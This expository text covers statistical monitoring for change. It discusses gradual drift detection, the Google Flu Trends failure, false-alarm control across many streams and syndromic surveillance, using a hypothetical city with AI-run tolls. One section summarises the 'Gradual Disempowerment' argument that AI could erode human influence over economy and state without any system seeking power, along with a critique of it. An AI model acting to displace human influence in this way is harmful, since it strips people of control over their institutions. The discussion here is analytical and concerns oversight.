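In 2012, Ross and colleagues tested three methods for deciding when a classifier should start learning afresh, all designed mainly for abrupt change, on gradual drift. They took artificial data in which the correct labels had suddenly reversed and made the labels reverse gradually, over 100 observations. On one dataset, a nearest-neighbour classifier got 87% of its answers right with the best method, 82% with Ross and colleagues' own and 80% with the third. However, the best method had no way to fix its false alarm rate in advance, so its users would not know how often to expect an alarm when nothing had changed.

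Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, measured detection delays on simulated data whose average fell by 0.04 standard deviations a step for 100 steps and then stayed level. Two methods that look for sudden changes took 53 to 65 steps to raise an alarm, even though one of them was given the exact averages before and after the decline. By then the average had fallen by more than two standard deviations. A model built for gradual decline took 22 or 23 steps.

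The standard methods also mistimed the decline, reporting one sudden change near its middle and missing its end in all 30 runs. In the toll city, this could undermine the repair as well as the alarm. Officials who thought drivers had finished changing might survey them halfway through the drift and certify a baseline that would soon be out of date.

Browne blames part of the problem on references that move with the drift. But Browne gave the gradual model the rate of decline to within about 10%, an advantage the toll city would not have. Wider limits gave similar results with longer delays.

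### Slow change across a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could cause people to permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in steps too small to cause alarm. This could happen without any sudden jump in what AI can do, and without any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Companies and governments also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which limits how badly they can treat people. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if AI does most of the work and provides most of the tax revenue. Companies that kept people in charge would lose to faster competitors. The winners could then spend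 their profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation, so people's loss of influence in one area would speed up the loss in others.

All this could happen while every AI system met its own specification. A city might have separate proofs for its toll system, its hospital's triage system and its benefits office, and none would cover residents' shrinking influence over all three. Kulveit and colleagues also think economic growth could hide the change. They propose measuring it with figures such as AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws.

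Such figures could provide fixed baselines. For example, workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Setting the tolerance is harder, because no proof shows that people keep control of their government as long as labour's share stays above 40%, or any other number. Without something like an envelope, a monitor could detect a large shift in society but couldn't show whether it was too large.

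In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes the decline worse. People also organise against technologies that threaten them. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so Jedlička expects their paths to branch, reverse or jump, and doubts that the whole world will decline in the same way.

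This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that police and armies run by AI could stop protests before they had any effect, and that countries which limit AI may fall behind those that don't. No society has ever stopped needing human labour, so neither side can test its case on one.

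If Jedlička is right, slow drift may also end abruptly. Drivers in the toll city might grow a little more resentful each month, with almost no effect on traffic, and then organise a boycott within a week. The city would need one detector for drift and another for sudden change.

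## Google Flu Trends and its late recognition

Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. It assumed that certain searches rise and fall with visits to the doctor. When that assumption stopped holding, the estimates ran too high for well over a year before the press noticed. The service had no safety proof that a change could invalidate, but anyone could have tested its estimates against the official figures every week, because both were public.

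### From search queries to doctor visits

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits in which the patient has a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The figure comes out one to two weeks late, and Google's engineers wanted an estimate within a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explain how they built it. They took the 50 million most common queries in the United States and calculated what share of all searches each one made up, week by week. They then tested every query separately to see how well it tracked the CDC's figure in nine regions. Adding up the 45 best queries gave the best fit to data they had held back. (Number 81 on the list was "oscar nominations", which also peak in winter.) If Q is the share of searches that use the 45 queries,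 and P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the model is

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ logit(Q) + ε,

where logit(P) is log(P/(1 − P)) and ε is the error. The engineers estimated β₀ and β₁ from 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions. On 42 later weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

Because β₀ and β₁ are fixed, the model assumes that people with flu keep searching as they did between 2003 and 2007. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that in a pandemic, worried healthy people might search too and inflate the estimates.

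### Two failures

Google announced Flu Trends on 11 November 2008, and the next day its *How we help track flu trends* (2008) presented the service as a use of search data for the public good. Swine flu reached the United States the following spring. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) reported in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that the model's estimates for this first wave were 30 to 40 times too low. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, reported a correlation of 0.29 between the model's estimates and official data during the wave. Searches for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, which had made up 48% of the model's search volume, had declined.

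On 24 September 2009, Google switched to a new model with about 160 queries, fitted partly to data from the pandemic's first months. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, wrote that annual updates would continue, but the next one came only in 2013.

By then the model had failed in the other direction, by overestimating flu. For the week starting 13 January 2013, Google estimated 10.56% of doctor visits while the CDC's figure was 4.52%, as Copeland, Romano and colleagues later acknowledged on Google's behalf in *Google Disease Trends*. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Flu Trends had greatly overestimated the season's peak.

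A critical analysis followed in *Science* in March 2014, which found that a simple projection from official data three weeks old was more accurate than Google's estimate for the current week. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up by the same researchers, repeated the article's main finding that Google's estimates were too high, and counted overestimates in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013.

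Google revised the model in 2013 and again in 2014. Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (August 2015) that it would stop running its own public site and instead give the search data to the CDC and university researchers.

### How soon the error was detectable

Suppose someone had started betting against Flu Trends in the week of 21 August 2011, expecting 90% of its estimates to be too high. If the estimates were unbiased, about half would be too high, so fair odds would multiply the bettor's wealth by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 after each overestimate and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 after any other week. At the observed rate of 100 overestimates in 108 weeks, that wealth would pass 1,000 times the starting amount in about 16 weeks, by early December 2011. Even if the eight other weeks had all come first, it would have taken 42 weeks, until June 2012, still half a year before the winter in which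 the estimates went badly wrong.

This is an illustrative calculation, not a published result, and it makes the bettor look more successful than it should, partly because the starting week was chosen with hindsight. A bettor who had started in 2009, when the new model was doing well, might have lost nearly everything by August 2011. Starting a new bettor every week solves this problem, and the toll city could start one every day.

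A more serious problem is that the errors were correlated. Lazer and colleagues found that one week's error helped to predict the next. Twelve overestimates in a row are enough to raise the bettor's wealth past 1,000. If each week were an independent coin toss, the chance of overestimates in all of any given 12 weeks would be about 1 in 4,000. If an unbiased model's errors kept the same sign from one week to the next 90% of the time, the chance would be 16%. Betting only on every fourth week would reduce it to about 1%, but the bettor's wealth would then not pass 1,000 until November 2012, after about 65 weeks.

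The official figures also changed after publication. The CDC first reported 4.3% for the week of 30 December 2012, and Copeland and colleagues later gave 4.65%. An estimate of 4.5% would have been above the first figure and below the second. Revisions this small don't matter when Google's estimate is 8.6%, but they could have changed the outcome of some bets in the quieter months of 2011.

Allowing for all this, a careful monitor could probably have raised an alarm at some point in 2012.

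### Why recognition took longer

Few people were checking Flu Trends, and the published checks used old data. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) compared it with official surveillance, but only for seasons up to 2007–08. Cook and colleagues' paper used data that stopped at the end of 2009. It came out on 19 August 2011, two days before the start of the run of overestimates that Lazer and colleagues counted. Google evaluated the model after each season and judged that it was performing well.

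These checks also relied heavily on correlation, which can be high even when the estimates are far too large. An estimate that is always double the truth correlates perfectly with it. Olson and colleagues found an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.90 for 2012–13, a season in which Google's estimate of the excess illness due to flu was 2.7 times the official one.

Google's engineers measured errors in percentage points, which made the 2011–12 error look small. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was about 65% higher than the CDC's figure, but flu was rare that winter, so the gap was only 1.1 points, about a fifth of the gap a year later. Copeland and colleagues list it as the largest error before 2012–13 but still conclude that the model had performed quite well. They cared mainly about when a season started and peaked, and less about its size. But the timing was also wrong by Olson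 and colleagues' measure, with Google's estimates showing the season starting eight weeks before the official data did in both 2011–12 and 2012–13.

It is also hard to tell an early warning from a mistake. On 15 January 2013, WBUR's *More On Google Flu Trends* (2013) quoted Keith Winstein, an MIT graduate student who had noticed that Google's latest finalised estimate was twice the CDC's figure. He said it was too soon to tell whether Google was "wrong or just prescient". A blog post that month, *Bad flu season this year* (2013), treated the official data as about two weeks behind Google's. The CDC's figures never rose to match Google's, and by 26 January Winstein had published a chart titled *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*.

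Google had an automatic monitor that detected sudden jumps in searches and removed them from the model. The engineers had designed it for the three-to-seven-day rise in searches that news coverage usually causes, but in 2012–13 searches stayed high all season.

Outsiders could see the gap but couldn't investigate it, because Google never published the list of queries. Lazer and colleagues also found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's results for earlier years contained results from the 2008 model. They tried to ask Google about inconsistencies in its data but couldn't reach anyone.

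So the error was probably detectable in 2012, and outsiders recognised the worst of it in January and February 2013. The overestimates of 2011–12 got little attention until the Science article in March 2014, which appeared 27 months after the bettor's wealth would have passed 1,000 in the simplest calculation.

### What recalibration would have done

Google had promised annual updates, but according to Copeland and colleagues it skipped them because the 2009 model was still performing well. Stefansen (2014), however, says in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* that Google retrained the original model once a year. After the 2012–13 season, the engineers calculated what other models would have estimated. In the table, the retrained model uses the original method with data up to 2012. Elastic net is a form of regression that limits the weight on each query.

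| Week starting | CDC | Google's live estimate | Retrained model | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

In the worst week, retraining would have removed only about 40% of the error. Elastic net does much better, but the engineers chose it after they knew how the season had turned out.

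Correcting the estimates every week works better than retraining once a year. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, fitted a model that adjusts each new estimate using the official figures and Google's estimates from the preceding weeks. This would have cut the mean squared error from 5.75 to 0.62 in 2012–13, and by an average of 44% in the other four seasons they studied. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also found that adding search data to a constantly updated model reduced the average error by 16% to 53% compared with using official data alone.

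Kandula and Shaman think critics have overstated the failure. Most earlier studies compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. The CDC's first figures were also wrong. Excluding 2012–13, Google's estimates had a mean squared error about 2.5 times that of those first figures, which came out about a week after the estimates. The objection to using final figures is fair when applied to the claim that projections from three-week-old official data did better, because health officials would have had to make those projections from provisional data. But the 2012–13 estimates were still poor when compared with the CDC's first figures, with a mean squared error 33 times as large.

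Weekly correction would have made Flu Trends more useful, but it could have hidden the change in people's searches, so a monitor would still have had to test the uncorrected estimates. Even a modest repair makes detection harder. After Google's 2013 revision, the estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the estimated peak was still about 30% too high. The bettor from the earlier calculation would have finished those 31 weeks with wealth of only 1.9.

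### What changed people's searches

Copeland and colleagues blamed heavy news coverage of the severe 2012–13 season, which they thought had led worried people to search for flu. In eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, Stefansen says that Americans made more flu-related searches in early 2013 than ever before.

Lazer and colleagues reply that bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 probably got at least as much coverage, and the 2009 model handled both. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Google had fitted that model to data from both periods. Their better objection is that the estimates were already about 65% too high in January 2012, a year before the coverage that Google blamed.

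They suspect changes to Google's search service. Google reported in June 2011 that it had started suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Someone who looks up flu and then clicks on a suggested search for flu treatments adds a query without being any more likely to be ill. The long run of overestimates began two months after the first of these reports, and searches for flu treatments rose and fell with the model's errors. Winstein (2013), in *The 2012–2013 Divergence of Google Flu Trends*, also found overestimates in France, which a change to a worldwide search service could explain more easily than American news could. This evidence is circumstantial, and outsiders can't settle the question without the list of queries.

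Overfitting is a third possible cause. With 50 million queries to choose from and only 1,152 data points, some queries will match flu by luck, or because they also peak in winter. This probably explains part of the failure in 2009, when flu arrived in spring and the model missed it because it relied partly on winter searches. Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for 2011–13, because the second model had tracked national flu levels well for almost two years after its launch.

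Little of this was a response to Flu Trends itself. In the one documented case, the New York Times printed one of the model's queries at launch, and Google immediately saw more searches for it. That is performative drift, but it affected a single query. The high estimates of January 2013 may also have alarmed people into searching. MIT News quotes a friend of Winstein's who cited Flu Trends as evidence that the season seemed to be the worst ever. Nobody has measured whether such people then searched more.

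The new virus and most of the news coverage were exogenous drift. The changes to Google's search service were too, even though Google also made the flu model, because they would have happened without it. A toll system changes what every driver pays, so it would probably provoke a much stronger response than a website that charts flu levels.

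## False alarms when many social indicators are watched

A single official figure was enough to check the national estimate from Google Flu Trends, but the toll city has reason to watch many figures, because an average can hide a change among commuters or on football evenings. Suppose the city tracks 500 indicators, one for each combination of bridge, hour and type of driver. Each has its own CUSUM, with an average run length to false alarm of 1,000 days. If the indicators are independent, the city will get a false alarm about every two days.

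To get back to one false alarm in 1,000 days overall, the city has to set each CUSUM to one in 500,000 days. The average delay in detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in a single indicator then rises from about 31 days to about 80, a fairly small increase for making false alarms 500 times rarer. In simulations by Halme and Koivunen, CUSUM's delay grew linearly with log γ, with a slope of 1/D. For this shift the slope is eight days, and log 500 is 6.2, so the increase is about 50 days.

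The city can detect a change much sooner if several indicators shift together. If 25 of them shift by half a standard deviation, their combined evidence builds up 25 times as fast as the evidence from one, and a CUSUM on their total detects the change in about two days. This assumes that the indicators' noise is independent, that they all shift on the same day by a known amount, and, least realistically, that the city knew in advance which 25 to add up. If the city averages all 500 instead, the delay is about 26 days, because the 475 unchanged indicators add only noise. If it waits for the first alarm from 500 separate detectors, the delay is roughly five weeks.

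### When to pool the evidence

*Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) proposes running a CUSUM on each stream and raising an alarm when their sum passes a threshold. For independent streams, this gives the shortest possible detection delay whichever streams change, but only in the limit of very rare false alarms. With ordinary settings, noise from the unchanged streams can hide a change in one or two. The opposite approach uses only the largest CUSUM, so it ignores weaker evidence from the other streams.

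Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, found a compromise. They assume that a share p₀ of the streams will change, and a stream with evidence ℓ contributes

log(1 − p₀ + p₀e^ℓ)

to the total. With p₀ at 10%, evidence of 1 contributes only 0.16, while evidence of 10 contributes 7.7. Weak evidence, which is mostly noise, therefore counts for little. Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, refined the weighting and compared the methods on 100 simulated streams, some of which shifted by one standard deviation. The table gives average delays in observations, with γ at about 5,000.

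| Streams that change, out of 100 | Strongest single stream | Sum of CUSUMs | Mixture with p₀ = 10% | Chan's weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The strongest-stream rule works best when only one stream changes, but the plain sum works better than it once more than about five change. The gap is much wider with 10,000 streams, where the strongest-stream rule takes 33 observations to detect a change in one stream and the sum takes 247.

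The simulations in the table assume all affected streams change at once, but people's responses often spread from one group to the next. The plain sum suits this better because each CUSUM has its own estimated starting date. When Chan staggered the changes, the sum detected shifts of half a standard deviation slightly faster than the new weighting did (20.7 observations against 23.0), but it was slower for shifts of 1.3 standard deviations (10.0 against 8.0).

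A pooled alarm shows that something has changed, but not which indicators. Identifying them takes longer because the city needs enough evidence from each one. The city can switch to its fallback on a pooled alarm, but it must know which indicators changed to repair the model.

### Which error rate to control

Statisticians who run many tests at once usually limit one of three quantities. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm. The per-family error rate is the expected number of false alarms, which for the city's 500 original detectors is about 180 a year. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of alarms that are false.

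These definitions come from studies that end, and they are hard to apply to a monitor that never stops. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, proved that no detector with a finite average run length can keep the family-wise error rate or the FDR below 100% at every moment when someone might act. Such a detector is certain to raise an alarm eventually, even if nothing has changed. If nothing has changed and an official acts on that first alarm, every indicator flagged is a false alarm. Raising γ from 1,000 days to 10,000 delays the alarm but does not prevent it.

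In their simulations of 100 streams, an older method kept the FDR to 5% on any date fixed in advance. When the user instead acted on the first alarm, that alarm was false in 91% of the runs in which nothing had changed. The toll city would act on the first alarm, so a guarantee for fixed dates is of little use to it.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose dividing the error by the expected monitoring time, a measure they call error over patience. If the city renews the system's licence every year, it can limit this ratio to 0.05/365 a day. The FDR is then at most 5% whenever the city acts during the year, even if it uses the data to choose when.

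Their method gives each indicator an e-detector, the running total of bets that restart every day. It ranks the 500 totals, finds the largest r for which the r-th largest total is at least 3.65 million divided by r, and reports the top r indicators. An indicator that changes alone therefore needs a total of 3.65 million, but 25 that change together need only 146,000 each. For a shift of half a standard deviation, this lower threshold shortens the detection delay by about 26 days.

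In a simulation of 100 streams, half shifted by half a standard deviation. Separate detectors with no adjustment for the number of streams took 68 observations to identify 80% of the changed streams, but they raised a false alarm in 97% of runs without a change. The new method took 77 observations and raised a false alarm in 3% of such runs. Using the strictest threshold for every stream took 112 observations and raised false alarms in those runs no less often than the new method.

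Chen, Zhang and Poor (2020), in *A False Discovery Rate Oriented Approach to Parallel Sequential Change Detection Problems*, showed that under FDR control the average delay need not grow with the number of streams. If the share of streams that change stays the same, adding streams also adds true alarms, which keep the threshold from rising. If the limit is instead on the chance of any false alarm, the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of streams. Under that limit, going from 500 indicators to 5,000 would add about 18 days to the toll city's delay in detecting a half-standard-deviation shift. Their result assumes independent streams and a known probability distribution for the dates of the changes.

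False discovery rate (FDR) control seems better for choosing which indicators to investigate than for deciding whether to withdraw the system. An FDR of 5% doesn't mean that an alarm has a 95% chance of being right. Until drivers change their behavior, every alarm is false, and the city cares how often that happens.

### Holidays, elections and other common shocks

The indicators in a city are not independent. Drivers sit in the same jams, and Xie and colleagues note that people in social networks are influenced by their friends as well as their own past behaviour. If the 25 indicators that shift together have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, their noise no longer cancels out, and pooling takes about ten days to detect the shift instead of two. If the city overlooks the correlation and keeps its old threshold, the pooled CUSUM will raise a false alarm about every ten days.

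Betting tests handle this kind of dependence well. Shin and colleagues point out that an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, however the streams are related. The city can average its 500 totals, raise an alarm when the average reaches 1,000, and guarantee an average run length of at least 1,000 days. The ranking rule also works when indicators are dependent. But each bet must be fair given the history of all the indicators, not just its own. For example, a bet on one bridge might be fair given that bridge's history but unfair given that the other bridge was jammed yesterday.

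An election or a public holiday causes a different problem because it moves the indicators themselves. On Christmas Day almost every traffic count is abnormal, so hundreds of bets against normal traffic can win at once. The ranking rule then makes further false alarms more likely. If 100 indicators pass the threshold because of the holiday, the total that each further indicator needs falls from 3.65 million to about 36,000.

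The city can remove regular patterns before testing. In *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026) removed day-of-week patterns from phone data before looking for changes in the movements of 41 young people. The effects of elections are harder to remove because elections come every few years and no two are alike. Another option is to cap the evidence from any one day. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tried bets that multiply the wealth by at most 1.5 per observation, so a three-day holiday could multiply it by no more than 3.4. Over a 30-day election campaign, the factor could still reach about 190,000.

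The city could also subtract the average movement of all 500 indicators from each one. This would remove most of the effect of an election, but also any real change that affected all drivers equally, which may be the most dangerous kind. Subtracting the movement of the same indicators in a similar city, with the same elections but no AI-run tolls, would be safer.

### Indicators chosen after seeing the data

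Suppose an official picks the indicator that moved most over the past month and tests it on that month's data as if it were the only one. If nothing has changed, the largest of 500 independent monthly averages will typically be about three standard errors above normal. That looks like a shift of half a standard deviation in the daily values, so the test will probably find a change that never happened. The official should either use the threshold for 500 indicators or test the chosen indicator only on data collected after choosing it.

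The list of indicators will also change as the city closes roads and installs sensors. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) presents a method that controls the FDR while sensors join and leave. That solves the statistical problem, but somebody could still quietly drop an indicator because it kept raising alarms.

The simplest protection is to take the list of indicators from the safety proof and fix it before launch. If the proof depends on 12 statements about drivers, the city needs 12 indicators. At an overall rate of one false alarm per 1,000 days, a half-standard-deviation shift in one of them takes about 51 days to detect, compared with 80 for a list of 500. The other 488 may help explain why drivers have changed, but they don't need to be able to trigger the fallback.

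### What false alarms cost

The city can tolerate many false alarms if each one only sends somebody to check a sensor. But if an alarm brings back the old price list, a false one worsens traffic until the city restores the system. Drivers who have seen the tolls disappear twice may also treat the next rise as temporary and put off their trips, which could push their response outside the envelope.

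Suppose a city watches a single indicator, and drivers' response drops from 3% to 1% about once every five years. If a false withdrawal does as much harm as running the system for ten days after such a drop, a rough calculation shows that total harm is lowest when the threshold gives a false alarm about every 1,500 days. If a false withdrawal does only as much harm as one such day, the best threshold gives a false alarm about every six months. A city can therefore use a much more sensitive monitor if switching to its fallback does little harm.

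Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore alerts. Martin and colleagues warn of this alert fatigue among staff, and of needless follow-up. They set their detector to a 20% chance of a false alarm per person in any seven days. At that rate, a clinic following all 41 participants at once could have as many as eight false alarms a week.

In the toll city, a false alarm every two days and a real change every five years would mean about 900 false alarms for each real one. An official might understandably dismiss them all, and would be right 99.9% of the time but miss the real change. If false alarms came once every 1,000 days instead, there would be fewer than two for each real change, and it would be reasonable to take every alarm seriously.

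### Graded alarms

The city could use two levels of alarm instead of one. The first would start an investigation, and only the second would trigger the fallback. Suppose that, across all 500 indicators, the first level gives a false alarm every 100 days on average and the second every 10,000. If one indicator shifts by half a standard deviation, the first alarm comes after about 62 days on average and the second after about 99, compared with 80 for a single alarm that gives a false alarm every 1,000 days.

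If the investigation takes a week and settles the question, the city can withdraw the system after about 69 days, before the single-threshold alarm would have sounded. But this works only if the investigators collect new evidence, for example by surveying drivers. Looking again at the same traffic counts adds no information beyond what the detector already used. And if the investigators routinely ignore first-level alarms, the fallback comes 19 days later than with one threshold.

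Automatically restoring the old prices if officials can't explain an alarm within a week would prevent that. The rate of false withdrawals then depends on the share of false alarms they can explain. There will be one false withdrawal every 1,000 days if they can explain nine out of ten, and one every 200 days if they can explain only half.

After a first-level alarm, the city could also reduce harm during the investigation, for example by taking the system off every bridge but one. That bridge would still provide good data, but the city would learn nothing more about how drivers on the other bridges respond to the system. If the change was confined to one of those, the investigation might never find it.

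## How quickly health surveillance detects change in a population

Health departments already run monitors much like the toll city's, and researchers have measured how well they work. In syndromic surveillance, a department counts signs that people may be ill, such as emergency visits for fever or sales of diarrhoea medicine, without waiting for doctors to confirm a diagnosis. If a count is unusually high, the system raises an alarm.

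The idea for syndromic surveillance came from Milwaukee, where a parasite in the water supply caused an outbreak involving more than 400,000 people in 1993. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Syndromic Surveillance*, sales of diarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew about it. Interest in the method grew quickly after September 2001, because the first symptoms of a biological attack would probably look like flu.

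### From infection to public action

In 2004, a CDC working group published *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues), which describes a chain of ten events. People are exposed to a germ, develop symptoms and do something about them, such as buying medicine or going to hospital. The shop or hospital records this, processes the record and sends it to the health department. The department's software analyses the data and generates an alert. Officials then decide whether to investigate, and if they confirm an outbreak, they act.

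Timeliness is the time from exposure to the start of public action. By this definition, the toll city's 74-day response time for the drop from 3% to 1% becomes 64 days, because the last 10 days, when drivers return to their usual routes, come after the city has acted.

Sensitivity is the percentage of outbreaks that the system detects. To calculate it, a department needs another reliable data source that shows which outbreaks the system missed. Predictive value positive is the probability that an alert reflects a real outbreak. Buehler and colleagues warn that this probability will stay near zero for terrorism as long as attacks are extremely unlikely. They tell departments to count false alarms but don't define a false-alarm rate. Many studies instead use specificity, the share of outbreak-free days on which the system raises no alert. At 90% specificity, the system raises a false alarm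 on about one in ten outbreak-free days.

### Invented outbreaks in real data

Biological attacks are too rare to test a detector on, so researchers simulate outbreaks and add them to real records. Stoto (2002), in *Statistical issues in syndromic surveillance systems*, added 18 patients to a hospital's daily counts of flu-like illness, over either three days (a fast outbreak) or nine (a slow one). The table gives the chance that a detector had raised an alarm.

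| Outbreak | Outside the flu season | During the flu season |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | about 50% by day 2, nearly 100% by day 3 | 3–19% by day 3 |
| Slow | about 20% by day 6, 50% by day 9 | under 10% by day 9 |

The figures for the slow outbreak outside the flu season cover the three detectors that combined several days' data, and exclude a fourth that used only one day's. In winter, the threshold has to be high enough that flu doesn't set off the alarm, so the detectors miss almost every other outbreak. The toll city would have the same problem if drivers changed their behavior during long roadworks.

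In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added 310 simulated outbreaks to emergency department counts from the Seattle area. They set six detectors to give one alert every 100 days on the original data. The best detector, which adjusted for day of the week, month and holidays, found 54% of the outbreaks. The others found between 34% and 45%.

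The detection rate depended heavily on how many patients normally came in. The best detector found 85% of outbreaks when the usual count was 2 a day, but 28% when it was 60. If 35 extra people with flu-like illness arrived on one day, doubling the usual number, it raised an alarm 84% of the time, compared with 46% for 20 extra people. Jackson and colleagues point out that an alert doctor would probably notice the large surges anyway, and that the detectors were unreliable on the small or slow outbreaks where departments need them most.

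Doctors are the natural comparison for surveillance because they will eventually diagnose a case. *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues, 2006) simulated 3,000 releases of anthrax over Norfolk, Virginia, and added the resulting patients to real records of doctor visits. Doctors using routine blood tests identified the first case after 3.7 to 4.1 days on average, depending on which of three release sizes was used. The ranges in the table also span these three sizes.

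| Syndromic surveillance | One false alarm every 10 days | One false alarm every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks detected | 94–100% | 82–98% |
| Average time to alarm | 3.1–3.6 days | 4.3–5.1 days |
| Outbreaks detected before doctors did | 51–59% | 19–28% |
| Average time gained | 1.0–1.1 days | about 8 hours |

The average time gained counts as zero whenever doctors detect the outbreak first, so it is positive even in the last column. Buckeridge and colleagues say that one day can mean thousands of deaths in an anthrax attack. But they also note that some health departments routinely wait a day for a second alarm before acting, which could cancel the whole gain.

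### Outbreaks that really happened

Outbreak detectors have done very well in one test on real outbreaks and very badly in another. Issues in Science and Technology describes a contest in which four research teams searched 23 months of data from five metropolitan areas. At a rate of one false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best method found all eight outbreaks of respiratory illness. Two teams typically found them on the first day, and the other two about three days later. The teams also typically found six of the seven outbreaks of stomach illness within one to three days.

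*Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, by Balter, Weiss and colleagues, reports that the city's emergency department surveillance system detected none of the 49 outbreaks of stomach illness that the city investigated between November 2001 and August 2004. In 36 of them, few or no patients went to an emergency department. In others, patients went to hospitals outside the system, or arrived over days or weeks.

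The difference is probably due largely to how the researchers chose the outbreaks. In the contest, a separate team had identified the outbreaks in the data, so each one had left some trace there. New York's list came from other reports, and many of those outbreaks had left no trace in the emergency data. The New York test seems closer to the toll city's position, because drivers may change in ways that its traffic counts don't record.

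The Milwaukee outbreak was visible in drug sales in hindsight, but it was a poor guide to how well sales data would detect other outbreaks. *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks*, a review, reports that Kirian and colleagues found no significant correlation between drug sales and stomach illness in the San Francisco area. The sales data had a sensitivity of 4 to 14%.

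Seasonal flu is easier to detect because its outbreaks are large and come every year. *Utility of emergency call centre, dispatch and ambulance data for syndromic surveillance* cites a European study by Rosenkötter and colleagues in which emergency-call data had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 76% for flu. Ambulance data had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 100%. Balter and colleagues think such data may help officials recognise the start of the flu season sooner, but they want laboratory tests to confirm that flu has arrived and identify the circulating strains.

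### What became of the alarms

New York's system missed those 49 outbreaks but produced 236 alarms for vomiting or diarrhoea over the same period. Of the 98 citywide alarms, 73 came during the yearly outbreaks of norovirus and rotavirus, and officials believed that one increase, after the blackout of August 2003, was also real. They couldn't link any of the 138 local alarms to an outbreak.

The local alarms may still have been correct. Emergency departments do few laboratory tests for stomach illness, and patients had usually gone home before an alarm sounded. Burkom, Coberly and colleagues (2014) prefer the term "background alarm" because false alarms are hard to verify in real data and health departments never investigate many of their alerts.

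An investigation can also take too long to be useful during an outbreak. On 16 and 17 February 2004, New York's emergency departments saw 1,803 patients with vomiting, compared with an expected 1,487. The city sent five clinics specimen kits for 20 children and received specimens from ten children. Four of the five specimens tested for viruses were positive for a norovirus. The results arrived on 24 March, more than five weeks after the alarm. By then, outbreaks in schools and restaurants had also pointed to norovirus.

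England has a far larger system. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) describes software that checks more than 12,000 series of counts every day and raises about 100 alarms. Each series triggers an alarm only about once every four months, but an analyst has to score every alarm on questions such as its size and whether other data sources show the same thing. Of 67,505 alarms over about two years, fewer than 600 have scores from the second stage, in which a senior epidemiologist reviews the data. Epidemiologists judge about one in 1,000 alarms to be important for public health, and another six in 1,000 to be worth monitoring.

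Lake and colleagues trained simple classifiers to imitate these decisions. The best one identified 51.5% of the alarms that the epidemiologists considered important. It might help analysts decide what to look at first, but it would be a bad replacement for them. It also can't learn to find outbreaks that the epidemiologists overlooked.

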